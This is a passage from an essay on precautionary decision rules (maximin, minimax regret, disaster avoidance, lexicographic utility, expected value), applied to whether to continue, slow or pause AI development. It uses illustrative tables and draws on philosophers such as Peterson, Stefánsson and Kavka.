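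Others deny that there are any cases without probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins agrees, and adds that policymakers can't avoid choosing, since even doing nothing is a bet that the benefits of acting would be too small to justify the costs. Sunstein replies that a choice may reveal a number without there being any good reason to trust it. An observer could work out probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and thinks nobody has a basis for answering. Both sides have a point, because a government that pauses AI is acting as though the danger were above some break-even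 level, but it can't learn from its own choice whether the evidence supports that estimate.

The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually say something about a probability, such as that it is above 1% and below 5%. He largely concedes this, but says that rare cases do arise and that people are living through some now. AI may not be a case of pure uncertainty. Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, yet he found 10% reasonable and presumably would not have said the same of one in a trillion.

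Sunstein concludes that whether to follow maximin depends mainly on how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and on what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first, which is wise if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but foolish if that difference is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. A government would also be wrong to ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in benefits just because it might instead cause $10 million in losses. Making these comparisons doesn't require probabilities, but unlike maximin alone, it does require at least a rough idea of how much better or worse the outcomes are.

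He also points out that a society may face many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many other hazards that are likely to do great but not catastrophic harm. If it spends its whole budget on eliminating one of the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He adds that two examples earlier writers used to support maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

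Sunstein still thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those that AI might cause, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". This makes sense if excessive precaution only wastes money or delays benefits. But he also says maximin is most attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's. If a pause could also end in extinction, the worst cases may be equally bad.

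### When every option could end in extinction

Phillips-Robins describes a policymaker who uses maximin to prepare for a pandemic. Various policies would make a disaster less likely, but none would make it impossible. Every option has the same worst case, so the rule gives no guidance.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, because a change in the physical structure of space, triggered long ago in a remote galaxy, could reach the Earth at any moment and destroy it. In the worst case, then, everyone is about to die whatever anyone does, and the options differ only in how pleasant they make the time left. Maximin therefore implies that everybody should start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which Bostrom calls tempting but implausible. Limiting the rule to realistic threats would exclude this one,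 but it wouldn't help decide whether to pause if there is credible evidence that both continuing and pausing could end in extinction.

Bostrom's example also shows how a trivial difference can determine which option maximin favours. Suppose that continuing might lead to extinction by AI, and that pausing might lead to extinction by a plague. If the two are equally bad, maximin doesn't rank the options. If the AI would kill everyone quickly, while the plague would be slow and painful, pausing has the slightly worse worst case, so maximin favours continuing. But the plague might also come thirty years later, which would give people thirty more years of life. If that makes the plague slightly less bad overall, maximin favours pausing, even if the plague has a 50% chance of happening and the AI catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion.

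Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen option can also vary markedly with which possible states of the world the chooser lists, even if the decision rule and the values stay the same. They want the list to be realistic, avoiding both unfounded confidence and a refusal to use credible information. Such a list is hard to draw up for decisions about AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI involves "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. A chooser who lists only familiar dangers may miss the worst case, while one who tries to allow for every unknown danger will probably find extinction under every option.

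### Table B

Table B shows a simplified version of the choice, for comparing maximin with its rivals. Its numbers are invented and use Table A's scale, with 0 for extinction, 70 for an ordinary future and 100 for a very good one. The table includes no probabilities. The disaster in the second row might be a plague that would kill everyone unless advanced AI designed a cure in time.

**Table B. Values of three options in three states of the world (illustrative numbers)**

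| State of the world | Continue | Slow | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves uncontrollable | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| A disaster strikes that only advanced AI could prevent | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Neither | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Continuing ends in extinction if AI proves uncontrollable, and pausing ends in extinction if the disaster strikes. Slowing down partly succeeds in both cases. If AI proves uncontrollable, developers notice the loss of control late but in time to save a badly damaged civilisation. If the disaster strikes, AI is advanced enough to stop it, but only after many people have died.

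No option is dominated, because for any two options, each does better than the other in at least one state. Dominitz and Manski report that researchers almost all agree on discarding dominated options but disagree about how to choose among the rest.

Suppose the only options are Continue and Pause. Their worst values are both 0, so maximin gives a tie. *Leximin* extends maximin by breaking ties: it compares the next-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. The next-worst value is 100 under Continue and 70 under Pause, so leximin picks Continue.

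This result depends on how finely an analyst divides the states. Suppose the analyst splits "AI proves uncontrollable" into two states with the same values, one in which AI deceives its developers and one in which it improves too fast for them to keep up. From worst to best, Continue now has the values 0, 0, 100 and 100, and Pause has 0, 70, 70 and 70. The second-lowest value is 0 under Continue and 70 under Pause, so leximin switches to Pause. If the analyst also splits the disaster into two kinds of plague, leximin switches back to Continue. Leximin therefore fails the test that a harmless redescription should not change the ranking. Maximin passes because repeating a value doesn't change the lowest one.

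### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage thought Wald's rule too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he proposed a rule now known as *minimax regret*. The *regret* of an option in a given state is the difference between its value and the value of the best available option in that state. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min over *c* of { max over *s* of [ max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*) ] }.

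Here *d* runs over all the available options, including *c*. The rule needs values whose differences are meaningful, so a ranking of outcomes isn't enough. Regret in this sense measures how much better the chooser could have done, whether or not anyone survives to feel it.

Applied to the illustrative values in Table B, the formula gives these regrets:

| State of the world | Continue | Slow | Pause |
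|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves uncontrollable | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| A disaster strikes that only advanced AI could prevent | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| **Largest regret** | **70** | **40** | **100** |

If Continue and Pause are the only options, their regrets are the same as in this table, because Slow is not the best option in any state. Continue ranks first because its largest regret is 70, compared with 100 for Pause. Both options can end in extinction, but the world misses a very good future if Pause was the wrong choice and only an ordinary one if Continue was. This result assumes that the AI that prevents the disaster also brings about a very good future. If it brought about only an ordinary one, both largest regrets would be 70 and the options would tie.

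Adding Slow changes the result. Maximin picks it because its worst value is 40, while the others can fall to 0. Minimax regret also picks it, because its largest regret is only 40. It does fairly well against Continue on Sunstein's two questions. Slowing down turns the worst case from extinction into a damaged but surviving civilisation. It gives up a modest 10 if neither danger is real, but 40 if the disaster strikes. Someone who thinks the disaster is a serious possibility would not say they care little about gains of that size.

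Slow does well under maximin only because Table B assumes that it never ends in extinction. Real slowdowns offer no such guarantee, and in Table A, whose numbers are also illustrative, Slow has a 5% chance of extinction. The 40 in Table B could itself be an average. Suppose that, when ordinary methods fail to control AI, there are two possibilities. In one, slowing down gives developers enough time to find better methods, for a value of 80. In the other it doesn't, and everyone dies. If the other values stay the same, the three rules now disagree:

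| Rule | Result when Slow can also end in extinction |
|---|---|
| Maximin | A three-way tie, because every worst value is 0 |
| Leximin | Pause, because its next-worst value is 70, against 60 for Slow and 0 for Continue |
| Minimax regret | Slow, because its largest regret is 70, against 80 for Continue and 100 for Pause |

Researchers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret better expresses precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Hansson's in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover or die regardless. The chemical harms animals that drink the water. This harm counts as 5, and the death of the lake counts as 12. The worst case is a total harm of 17 if people add the chemical and the lake dies, against 12 if they do nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours adding the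 chemical, because the regret is 5 if people harm the animals needlessly, but 7 (12 minus 5) if they fail to save the lake. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes account of missed benefits. For AI, their argument favours minimax regret whether the missed benefit is a cure for cancer or a safer future after a pause.

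### Rankings that change with the menu

Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Gray, in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, considers eight rules for choice without probabilities. Only minimax regret fails the condition that adding or removing other options never changes the order of any two.

Under minimax regret, removing the lowest-ranked option can change how the other two rank. In Table B's illustrative numbers, Slow ranks first with a largest regret of 40, Continue second with 70, and Pause last. Now suppose that China refuses to take part in a pause, so Pause is no longer possible. If AI proves uncontrollable, the best available option is now Slow, at 40, so the regret of continuing falls from 70 to 40. The largest regret of slowing down is still 40, so the two options tie. If Slow were worth 39 in that state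 instead of 40, removing Pause would put Continue ahead.

The same can happen with the lake. Suppose engineers offer to replace all the water, which would certainly save the lake but cost 9. The largest regrets are now 9 for replacing the water, 8 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing. The new option ranks last, but including it changes the top-ranked option from adding the chemical to doing nothing.

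A defender of the rule can say that regret should depend on which options are available. Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because it measures how far an option could fall short of the best one available. Doing nothing about a danger is a bigger failing if others would have helped to stop it than if nobody could have. That is a plausible way to assign blame but a less convincing reason to change course, since the consequences of continuing and slowing down are the same whether or not a pause was ever possible. Someone who wants a particular result can also manipulate the rule by adding an option that nobody intends to choose, so a government using it needs to check that it could really carry out every option on the list.

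### Mixing the best case with the worst

Another way to soften maximin is to consider the best outcome as well as the worst. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the worst outcome a weight *α* between 0 and 1 and the best outcome the remaining weight:

score = *α* × worst value + (1 − *α*) × best value.

A chooser with *α* = 1 is using maximin. One with *α* = 0 is using *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome and ignores all the dangers. With the illustrative values in Table B, the scores are

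- Continue: 0 × *α* + 100 × (1 − *α*) = 100 − 100*α*
- Slow: 40 × *α* + 90 × (1 − *α*) = 90 − 50*α*
- Pause: 0 × *α* + 70 × (1 − *α*) = 70 − 70*α*

Slow scores higher than Continue when *α* is above 0.2, because 90 − 50*α* is then greater than 100 − 100*α*. So even a fairly optimistic chooser, who gives the best case three times as much weight as the worst, prefers to slow down. Pause never comes first. It has the same worst value as Continue and a lower best value, so it scores below Continue at every *α* except 1, where the two tie behind Slow.

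The rule scores an option only by its best and worst values, so it can leave out a great deal. If Continue were worth 1 instead of 100 when neither danger is real, its score would not change, because its best value would still be 100, in the disaster state. Yet almost anyone would find continuing much less attractive after that change.

It is also unclear how to set the weight *α*. An *α* of 0.2 can't mean a 20% chance of the worst case, because the worst case is a different event for each option. For Continue, it is that AI proves uncontrollable, and for Pause, it is a disaster that only AI could prevent. Someone who thinks the first is ten times as likely as the second can't express this by adjusting *α*, and the other rules that work without probabilities can't account for it either.

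## Choosing the option least likely to end in catastrophe

Suppose someone thinks AI is much more likely to prove uncontrollable than to be humanity's only protection against some other disaster. In Table B, whose numbers are invented, continuing and pausing can each end in extinction, so maximin ranks them equally. But this person thinks extinction is much more likely if we continue, and most people would treat that as a reason to pause. *Disaster avoidance* is a rule based on this reason: choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. If slowing down is also an option and only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the rule favours slowing down, because Table B assumes that it never ends in extinction.

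### Nuclear deterrence

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed the rule in 1980 as the disaster avoidance principle. He wanted to know whether a superpower should keep threatening its rival with nuclear retaliation. Keeping the threat risks nuclear war, while disarming risks letting the rival dominate the world. Nuclear war would be the worse disaster, but Kavka thought it less likely under deterrence than domination would be under disarmament. Maximin favours disarming, provided that disarming rules out nuclear war. Calculating expected value requires numbers that nobody can reliably supply. Kavka's principle favours deterrence because it lowers the overall chance of disaster, and he concluded that deterrence is permissible if judged by its consequences for everyone.

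Kavka meant the principle only for choices in which the chooser can rank the possible disasters by likelihood and by badness, but can't put trustworthy numbers on either. The disasters also have to be roughly comparable in badness, since otherwise it would make sense to accept a higher chance of the much milder one. The difference in likelihood has to be large enough to matter.

Even when the disasters are comparable, one may object to counting them equally. McMahan (1986) sets out an argument for American nuclear disarmament that gives more weight to the worse disaster. One of its premises is that a policy is superior if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. The increase must not be significantly greater than the decrease, and the policy must not have other serious drawbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are these:

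| Disaster | Deterrence | Disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 6% | 2% |
| Domination by the rival | 1% | 6% |
| Either | 7% | 8% |

Disaster avoidance favours deterrence, because the chance of war or domination is 7% with deterrence and 8% with disarmament. McMahan's premise favours disarmament, because disarming lowers the chance of war by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by only 5. A pause on AI raises the same question if it makes extinction less likely and permanent dictatorship more likely.

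A comparison of probabilities also leaves out how an option prevents disaster. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might put enough fallout and dust into the air to destroy humanity. Kavka argues that forming the intention can still be right, because it will very probably prevent the attack, and then the nation never has to act on it. He restricts this argument to cases where the stakes are enormous and the risk of having to do something evil is small, but disaster avoidance has no such restriction. A pause that relied on threats to bomb data centres would raise a similar problem, since the threats might keep everyone safe but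 carrying them out could be terrible.

### Where to draw the line

Disaster avoidance ranks options only once someone has decided what counts as a catastrophe. With the illustrative numbers in Table A, each of the three options comes first under one definition:

| What counts as a catastrophe | Continue | Slow | Pause | Least likely under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 8% | 5% | 3% | Pause |
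| Extinction or lasting collapse | 12% | 11% | 15% | Slow |
| Anything short of a very good future | 40% | 50% | 70% | Continue |

If lasting collapse counts as a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe under Slow is only one percentage point lower than under Continue and four points lower than under Pause. Extinction is more likely under Slow than under Pause, but that doesn't affect the choice because the rule counts all catastrophes as equally bad.

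Bostrom's *maxipok*, a related rule, could lead to the last row, extreme as it may look. Under maxipok, people who want to do good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe as either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example because technology stagnates forever. Someone who thought the ordinary future in Table A would be permanent stagnation would therefore count it as a catastrophe, and maxipok would favour Continue. The ordinary future wouldn't count as a catastrophe if people could still reach a very good future later. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, since preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only moral aim.

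One philosophical question that Stefánsson lists in *Catastrophic Risk* is what distinguishes catastrophes from other outcomes. Extinction is at least a natural place to draw the line, because humanity either survives or doesn't, whereas collapse comes in degrees. If the line is the death of half the world's population, a disaster that kills one person fewer doesn't count as a catastrophe, and disaster avoidance gives no reason to prevent it.

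Applying the rule to AI is also harder than applying it to Kavka's case, where the chooser had to decide only which of two disasters was more likely. Continuing and pausing each have several routes to catastrophe, and rankings of likelihood can't be added together. Someone may be sure that extinction through AI is more likely than either a war over enforcement or a permanent dictatorship, but not know whether it is more likely than the two combined. If the chance of extinction is 8% and the other two are 5% each, extinction is more likely than either one but less likely than both added together. The chooser therefore needs at least rough numbers, which the rule was supposed to work without.

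### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary rules of this kind are incoherent. He proved that they conflict with other principles he thought any good decision rule should satisfy, not that they contradict themselves.

One of his proofs concerns a rule called PP(α). Let X ≻ Y mean that X is better than Y, and X ~ Y that they are equally good. The rule has two clauses:

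- *More risk is worse.* If catastrophe is more likely under Y than under X, then X ≻ Y.
- *Equal risk is equally good.* If catastrophe is equally likely under X and Y, then X ~ Y.

The conflicting principle is *covariance*, the idea that an option improves if a bad outcome becomes less likely and nothing else changes. More exactly, suppose an option is more likely to lead to one outcome than to a better one. Swapping the states of the world that lead to each outcome must then make the option better.

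A small example with invented numbers shows the contradiction:

| Outcome | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary future | 30% | 60% |
| Very good future | 60% | 30% |

Suppose options X and Y are the same, except that the states that lead to an ordinary future under Y lead to a very good one under X, and vice versa. Covariance implies X ≻ Y. But catastrophe is equally likely under both, so PP(α) implies X ~ Y, which contradicts X ≻ Y.

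The equal-risk clause causes the contradiction. Peterson also assumed that the chooser can rank every option and respects dominance, but Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a version of the result without either assumption. His proof uses two catastrophes, one worse than the other. For example, one option might have a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of lasting collapse, and another the reverse. The equal-risk clause implies that the two options are equally good, which is hard to believe.

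Stewart accepts that defenders of precaution may reject the clause, and they lose little by doing so. They can still satisfy covariance by preferring the option with the lower risk and, when the risks are equal, comparing everything else, including how bad the catastrophes are.

Peterson's other proof is harder to escape because it doesn't use the equal-risk clause. It concerns a weaker rule, PP(δ), which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, examines in detail. Under PP(δ), X is better than Y if Y is more likely to end in catastrophe, provided that

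- the catastrophes are equally bad,
- neither is negligibly unlikely, and
- Y is "sufficiently" more likely than X to lead to one.

Peterson leaves "sufficiently" vague. If probabilities are available and *d* is the smallest sufficient difference, the rule is

P(catastrophe | Y) − P(catastrophe | X) ≥ *d* implies X ≻ Y.

PP(δ) conflicts with what Peterson calls the *Archimedean condition*, which requires that if the chances of the ordinary outcomes get worse, some non-negligible fall in the chance of catastrophe makes up for it exactly. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10, where −10 stands for the catastrophe. Cutting the chance of +10 to 15% and raising the chance of +5 to 35% makes the gamble worse by lowering its average below zero. Then cutting the chance of −10 to 15% and raising the chance of −5 to 35% brings the average back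 to zero.

The same exchange works in reverse, so a higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable if the ordinary outcomes improve enough. But none of the three provisos in PP(δ) depends on the ordinary outcomes, so once the difference in risk is sufficient, no improvement in them can make up for it. The "sufficiently more likely" clause of PP(δ) therefore contradicts the compensation clause of the Archimedean condition. Peterson's original proof also assumed dominance and a complete, transitive ranking.

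### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition. He argues that we call some outcomes catastrophic because no ordinary benefit, however large, can make up for them. Anyone who believes this will reject the condition, so the condition's conflict with PP(δ) is no surprise and doesn't show that precaution is incoherent. He also thinks a general theory shouldn't assume that an economic gain in one place can offset deaths in another.

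This answers the charge of incoherence, but it commits the defender to the view that no ordinary benefit justifies any increase in the risk of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem claims only that this view is consistent, not that it is right.

Boyer-Kassem also objects to PP(δ) itself, because in Peterson's formal version it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear reactor and a repair team that can use method X or method Y. Suppose, for illustration, that Y would kill the team in one state of the world, with a probability of 10%, and X would kill them in five other states, each with a probability of 4%. PP(δ) compares 10% with 4% and favours X, even though X has a 20% chance of killing the team. If the five states are merged into one, PP(δ) compares 10% with 20% and favours Y.

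Stefánsson replies that PP(δ) is a simple special case that should apply only when each option has a single possible catastrophe. If precaution causes problems even in that case, a more general principle that includes it has problems too. Disaster avoidance doesn't have the reactor problem because it uses the total probability of catastrophe, but it still conflicts with the Archimedean condition.

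Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's framework requires the chooser to list every possible outcome. Precaution may matter most when nobody can do so. One of his examples is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did to the ozone layer. The objection limits what Peterson has proved, but it is also a problem for disaster avoidance, because it is hard to choose the option least likely to end in catastrophe if the most likely catastrophe is one that nobody has thought of.

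### Small increases that add up

Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs. The philosopher Daniel Steel, one of the best known, objects only to the demand for exact compensation. He argues that without numbers, nobody can say exactly how much the chance of an excellent outcome would have to rise to offset a given rise in the chance of catastrophe.

Stefánsson's analysis avoids this objection by requiring only that the improvement be at least sufficient. He thinks people already accept such trade-offs. In 2018 he wrote that most are happy with AI research, although it plausibly raises the chance of catastrophe, because it promises fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses. Many of them may never have thought about the catastrophe, but the general claim is plausible, since few people would turn down an enormous benefit whenever it came with a non-negligible increase in risk.

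The weaker condition still conflicts with PP(δ) if preferences are transitive. Suppose, for illustration, that a difference in risk is sufficient when it reaches one percentage point, and consider four options:

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | Fairly good |
| B | 3.4% | Better, by enough to make B at least as good as A |
| C | 3.8% | Better again, by enough to make C at least as good as B |
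| D | 4.2% | Better still, by enough to make D at least as good as C |

PP(δ) doesn't rule out any single step, because each adds only 0.4 points of risk. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A. But D is 1.2 points riskier than A, so PP(δ) implies that A is better than D. The contradiction again comes from the "sufficiently" clause, which applies to the total increase in risk but not to the small increases that make it up. As with a probability cut-off, an AI company could get into this position by releasing a series of models.

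A defender could replace the sufficient difference with a fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, so that an option above the ceiling is always worse than one at or below it. Stefánsson shows that this version is compatible with transitivity. But combined with a suitably limited trade-off condition, it violates what he calls *sub-alternative dominance*. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts don't affect one another, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should prefer Boston for the whole year.

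Stefánsson uses the example of a regulator deciding whether to approve two farm chemicals. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the ceiling on total risk is 1%. Approving either chemical raises the risk in its own area from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the benefits justify the increase. Considered separately, each chemical should be approved by the regulator's own standard. But approving both would bring the total risk to about 1.2%, compared with about 0.6% if both were rejected, so the rule forbids approving both.

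This isn't obviously irrational, since the risks do add up, and Stefánsson allows that it may not be an inconsistency. But it causes a practical problem, because a regulator can't safely judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it and instead has to consider together every chemical anyone might ever want approved.

### Missing probabilities and incomparable values

Peterson suggested that his argument would also work for outcomes whose values can't be compared. Boyer-Kassem doubted it, but Stewart has shown how to extend the argument to such outcomes. Stewart asks which options are acceptable rather than which is better. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because they can't be compared. He also allows the chooser to have no view about whether some events are likelier than others.

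His version of the Archimedean condition concerns just one pair of options. X and Y have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely and exactly one of them catastrophic. Y is sufficiently more likely than X to end in catastrophe, but it is still acceptable. If *C*({X, Y}) is the set of acceptable options when the choice is between X and Y, the condition requires that at least one such pair exists for which

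Y ∈ *C*({X, Y}).

Under PP(δ), restated in the same terms, Y is never acceptable in a pair of this kind:

*C*({X, Y}) = {X}.

The two conditions contradict each other directly. The contradiction comes from the claim that Y is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, and it does not depend on transitivity, dominance or a complete ranking.

The proof is short because one condition is almost the denial of the other. It is useful because it shows exactly what defenders of PP(δ) have to believe, which is that no such trade-off is ever acceptable. They can't avoid the contradiction by saying that catastrophes and ordinary benefits are incomparable, because Y can be acceptable without being comparable to X. They also can't avoid it by pointing out that many likelihoods are unknown. PP(δ) gives no ranking when nobody can say whether catastrophe is more likely under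 X or Y, but a single pair for which somebody can say is enough to produce the contradiction.

How much benefit we lose by following this rule depends on what "sufficiently" means. Many people would refuse to raise the chance of extinction from 2% to 20% for any benefit, but far fewer would refuse a rise from 2% to 2.1% if it ended most disease. Stefánsson calls the view that no trade-offs are ever acceptable "simply too implausible to deserve serious discussion". He dismisses this view too quickly for the larger increase, though it is hard to disagree with him about very small ones.

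### Putting catastrophe first

In 2021, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed another approach, a complete decision rule that gives priority to avoiding catastrophe. Under *lexicographic utility*, the chooser compares the risk of catastrophe first and considers everything else only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only if the first letters match.

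In its simplest form the rule uses two scales. On the first, a catastrophe is worth −1 and every other outcome is worth 0. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. If EU₁ and EU₂ are an option's expected values on the two scales, then A is better than B when

EU₁(A) > EU₁(B), or EU₁(A) = EU₁(B) and EU₂(A) > EU₂(B).

Since EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, this rule is disaster avoidance with a tie-breaker. In Table A, whose numbers are illustrative, it ranks Slow first if lasting collapse counts as a catastrophe. If Continue also had an 11% chance of catastrophe, Slow and Continue would tie on EU₁, and the choice would depend on their ordinary costs and benefits.

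The rule avoids both of Peterson's contradictions because it has no equal-risk clause and does not satisfy the Archimedean condition. Its ranking is also complete and transitive. The only standard axiom it violates is *continuity*, which guarantees that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to the traveller as Bangkok. Under the lexicographic rule, any lottery between a very good future and extinction is worse than a certain ordinary future, however small the chance of extinction.

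The rule compares the probabilities of catastrophe directly, so it can rank options even for people who regard extinction as infinitely bad. For them, it can recommend a treaty that cuts the risk of extinction from 50% to 1%, which expected value cannot. The many-gods objection is also much weaker against this rule. If the alternative could cause a catastrophe too, that probability counts against the alternative, and the options can still be compared.

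A drawback of the lexicographic rule is that any difference in risk, however small, decides the choice. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of ending in extinction and would cure every known disease, while another has a 4.9999999% chance and would cure none. The difference is one in a billion, or about eight expected deaths among people now alive. The rule favours the second policy, although the first would save millions of lives a year. Nobody can estimate a risk that precisely, so the ranking could depend on a rounding error. Ordinary benefits would hardly ever affect a decision, because they count only when the risks are exactly equal, which would be very rare.

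The lexicographic rule could also have stopped the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, critics went to court because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The laboratory's safety review found no danger. But if a judge had thought there was a one-in-a-trillion chance that the critics were right, and no comparable risk of catastrophe in cancelling the project, the rule would have required the judge to stop it, however much physicists might have learned from it.

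### Softening the priority

A chooser could soften the rule by ignoring differences in risk below a fixed size and letting ordinary benefits decide those cases. This deals with the one-in-a-billion difference, but it allows the same chain of small increases as PP(δ). Ignoring any risk below a fixed level avoids that chain, but it has the problem that Stefánsson's chemicals illustrate and creates a sudden jump at the cut-off. A vague boundary makes the jump harder to see, but the chooser still has to decide what to do with risks near it.

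Bartha and DesRoches defend their model partly on the grounds that decision-makers facing a possible catastrophe often have only rough probabilities, so a simple rule may serve them better than an elaborate calculation with unreliable numbers. This argument supports using the rule when one option is clearly much safer, but it is a poor reason to choose Slow over Continue because of a difference between 11% and 12%, which is probably smaller than the error in either estimate.

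Another common complaint is that precaution can't explain how to divide resources between several catastrophes, or between catastrophes and lesser harms. Steel and Bartha's *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) uses lexicographic utility to answer this complaint, and proves which division is best under different assumptions. In a simple case, a government should spend each extra dollar on whichever danger it reduces most, so it should fund a cheap reduction in pandemic risk before an equally large but expensive reduction in AI risk. Taken literally, though, the rule would leave nothing for ordinary medicine as long as more spending on preventing catastrophe could make it even slightly less likely. A defender can reply that neglecting everything else would make a society poorer and less stable, which might raise the risk of catastrophe in the long run. That justifies some ordinary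 spending, but only as a means of preventing catastrophe.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) offer a more general model, which includes Bartha and DesRoches's version and ordinary expected utility as special cases. It also allows for ethical catastrophes. Their example is excluding men who have sex with men from giving blood. Health authorities defended this as a precaution against HIV, but it may itself be a serious wrong. Similarly, someone might count worldwide surveillance as an ethical catastrophe even if it enforced a pause and nobody died. The chooser then has to rank this catastrophe against extinction, and the probabilities alone can't settle that ranking.

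A filter gives catastrophe less than absolute priority. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) proposes one for people who think some acts are absolutely wrong. They discard every act that does too badly by a measure of duty, then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. If we adapt this to the illustrative numbers in Table A, a 6% limit on the chance of extinction would exclude Continue, and the choice between Slow and Pause would depend on all their merits. A one-in-a-billion difference in that chance would then matter only if it moved an option across the limit. But the result depends on where the limit is set, since a 10% limit would exclude no options and a 2% limit would exclude all of them.

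Stewart suggests reversing the order, so that trade-offs come first and precaution second. The chooser keeps each option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then uses a form of maximin to choose among them. If only one set of probabilities is reasonable, this is the same as maximising expected value, and a one-in-a-billion difference in risk matters only as much as its effect on expected value. Strong supporters of precaution may dislike this, because the first step can discard the safest option.

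## Weighing the chance of catastrophe against everything else at stake

Expected value gives catastrophe no special priority, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough risk. With the illustrative numbers in Table A, the three options come out as follows:

- Continue: 0.08 × 0 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.28 × 70 + 0.60 × 100 = 80.4
- Slow: 0.05 × 0 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.39 × 70 + 0.50 × 100 = 78.5
- Pause: 0.03 × 0 + 0.12 × 20 + 0.55 × 70 + 0.30 × 100 = 70.9

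Continue ranks first despite having the highest chance of extinction, because it also has the highest chance of a very good future. Readers who find this result alarming have reason to question the values assigned to the outcomes before they question the rule. Those values imply that it is worth accepting up to a 30% chance of extinction to turn an ordinary future into a very good one, and many people would refuse that gamble.

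### How bad extinction has to be

Suppose extinction is worth −*v* instead of 0, and the other values stay the same. This is a real change in the values, because extinction moves further away from everything else on the scale. The expected values become

- Continue: 80.4 − 0.08*v*
- Slow: 78.5 − 0.05*v*
- Pause: 70.9 − 0.03*v*

Slow becomes better than Continue when 0.03*v* is more than 1.9, so when *v* is above about 63. Pause becomes better than Slow when 0.02*v* is more than 7.6, so when *v* is above 380.

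Few people have a view about whether extinction is worth −63 or −380, but the numbers are easier to judge when expressed as a gamble. The largest chance of extinction worth accepting to turn an ordinary future into a very good one is 30 / (100 + *v*).

| *v* | Largest acceptable chance of extinction | Highest expected value (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Continue |
| 63 | 18% | Continue and Slow, about equal |
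| 200 | 10% | Slow |
| 380 | 6% | Slow and Pause, equal |
| 2,900 | 1% | Pause |

So, given these probabilities, someone who would accept a 25% chance of extinction for a very good future should continue, and someone who would accept no more than 5% should pause. As *v* grows, the chance of extinction matters more relative to everything else. For a very large *v*, expected value gives the same ranking as disaster avoidance with extinction as the threshold for disaster.

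### Whether future generations count

The choice of whose lives to count affects *v* the most. Later generations might outnumber the people alive today by many thousands to one, which is the usual reason for giving extinction an enormous negative value.

But counting future people also changes the other rows of the table. The ranking depends on how the loss from extinction compares with the gain from a very good future. At a *v* of 380, the loss in going from an ordinary future to extinction is 15 times the gain in going from an ordinary future to a very good one. If a very good future would contain ten times as many happy people as an ordinary one, the gain could be larger than the loss, and counting future generations would favour continuing.

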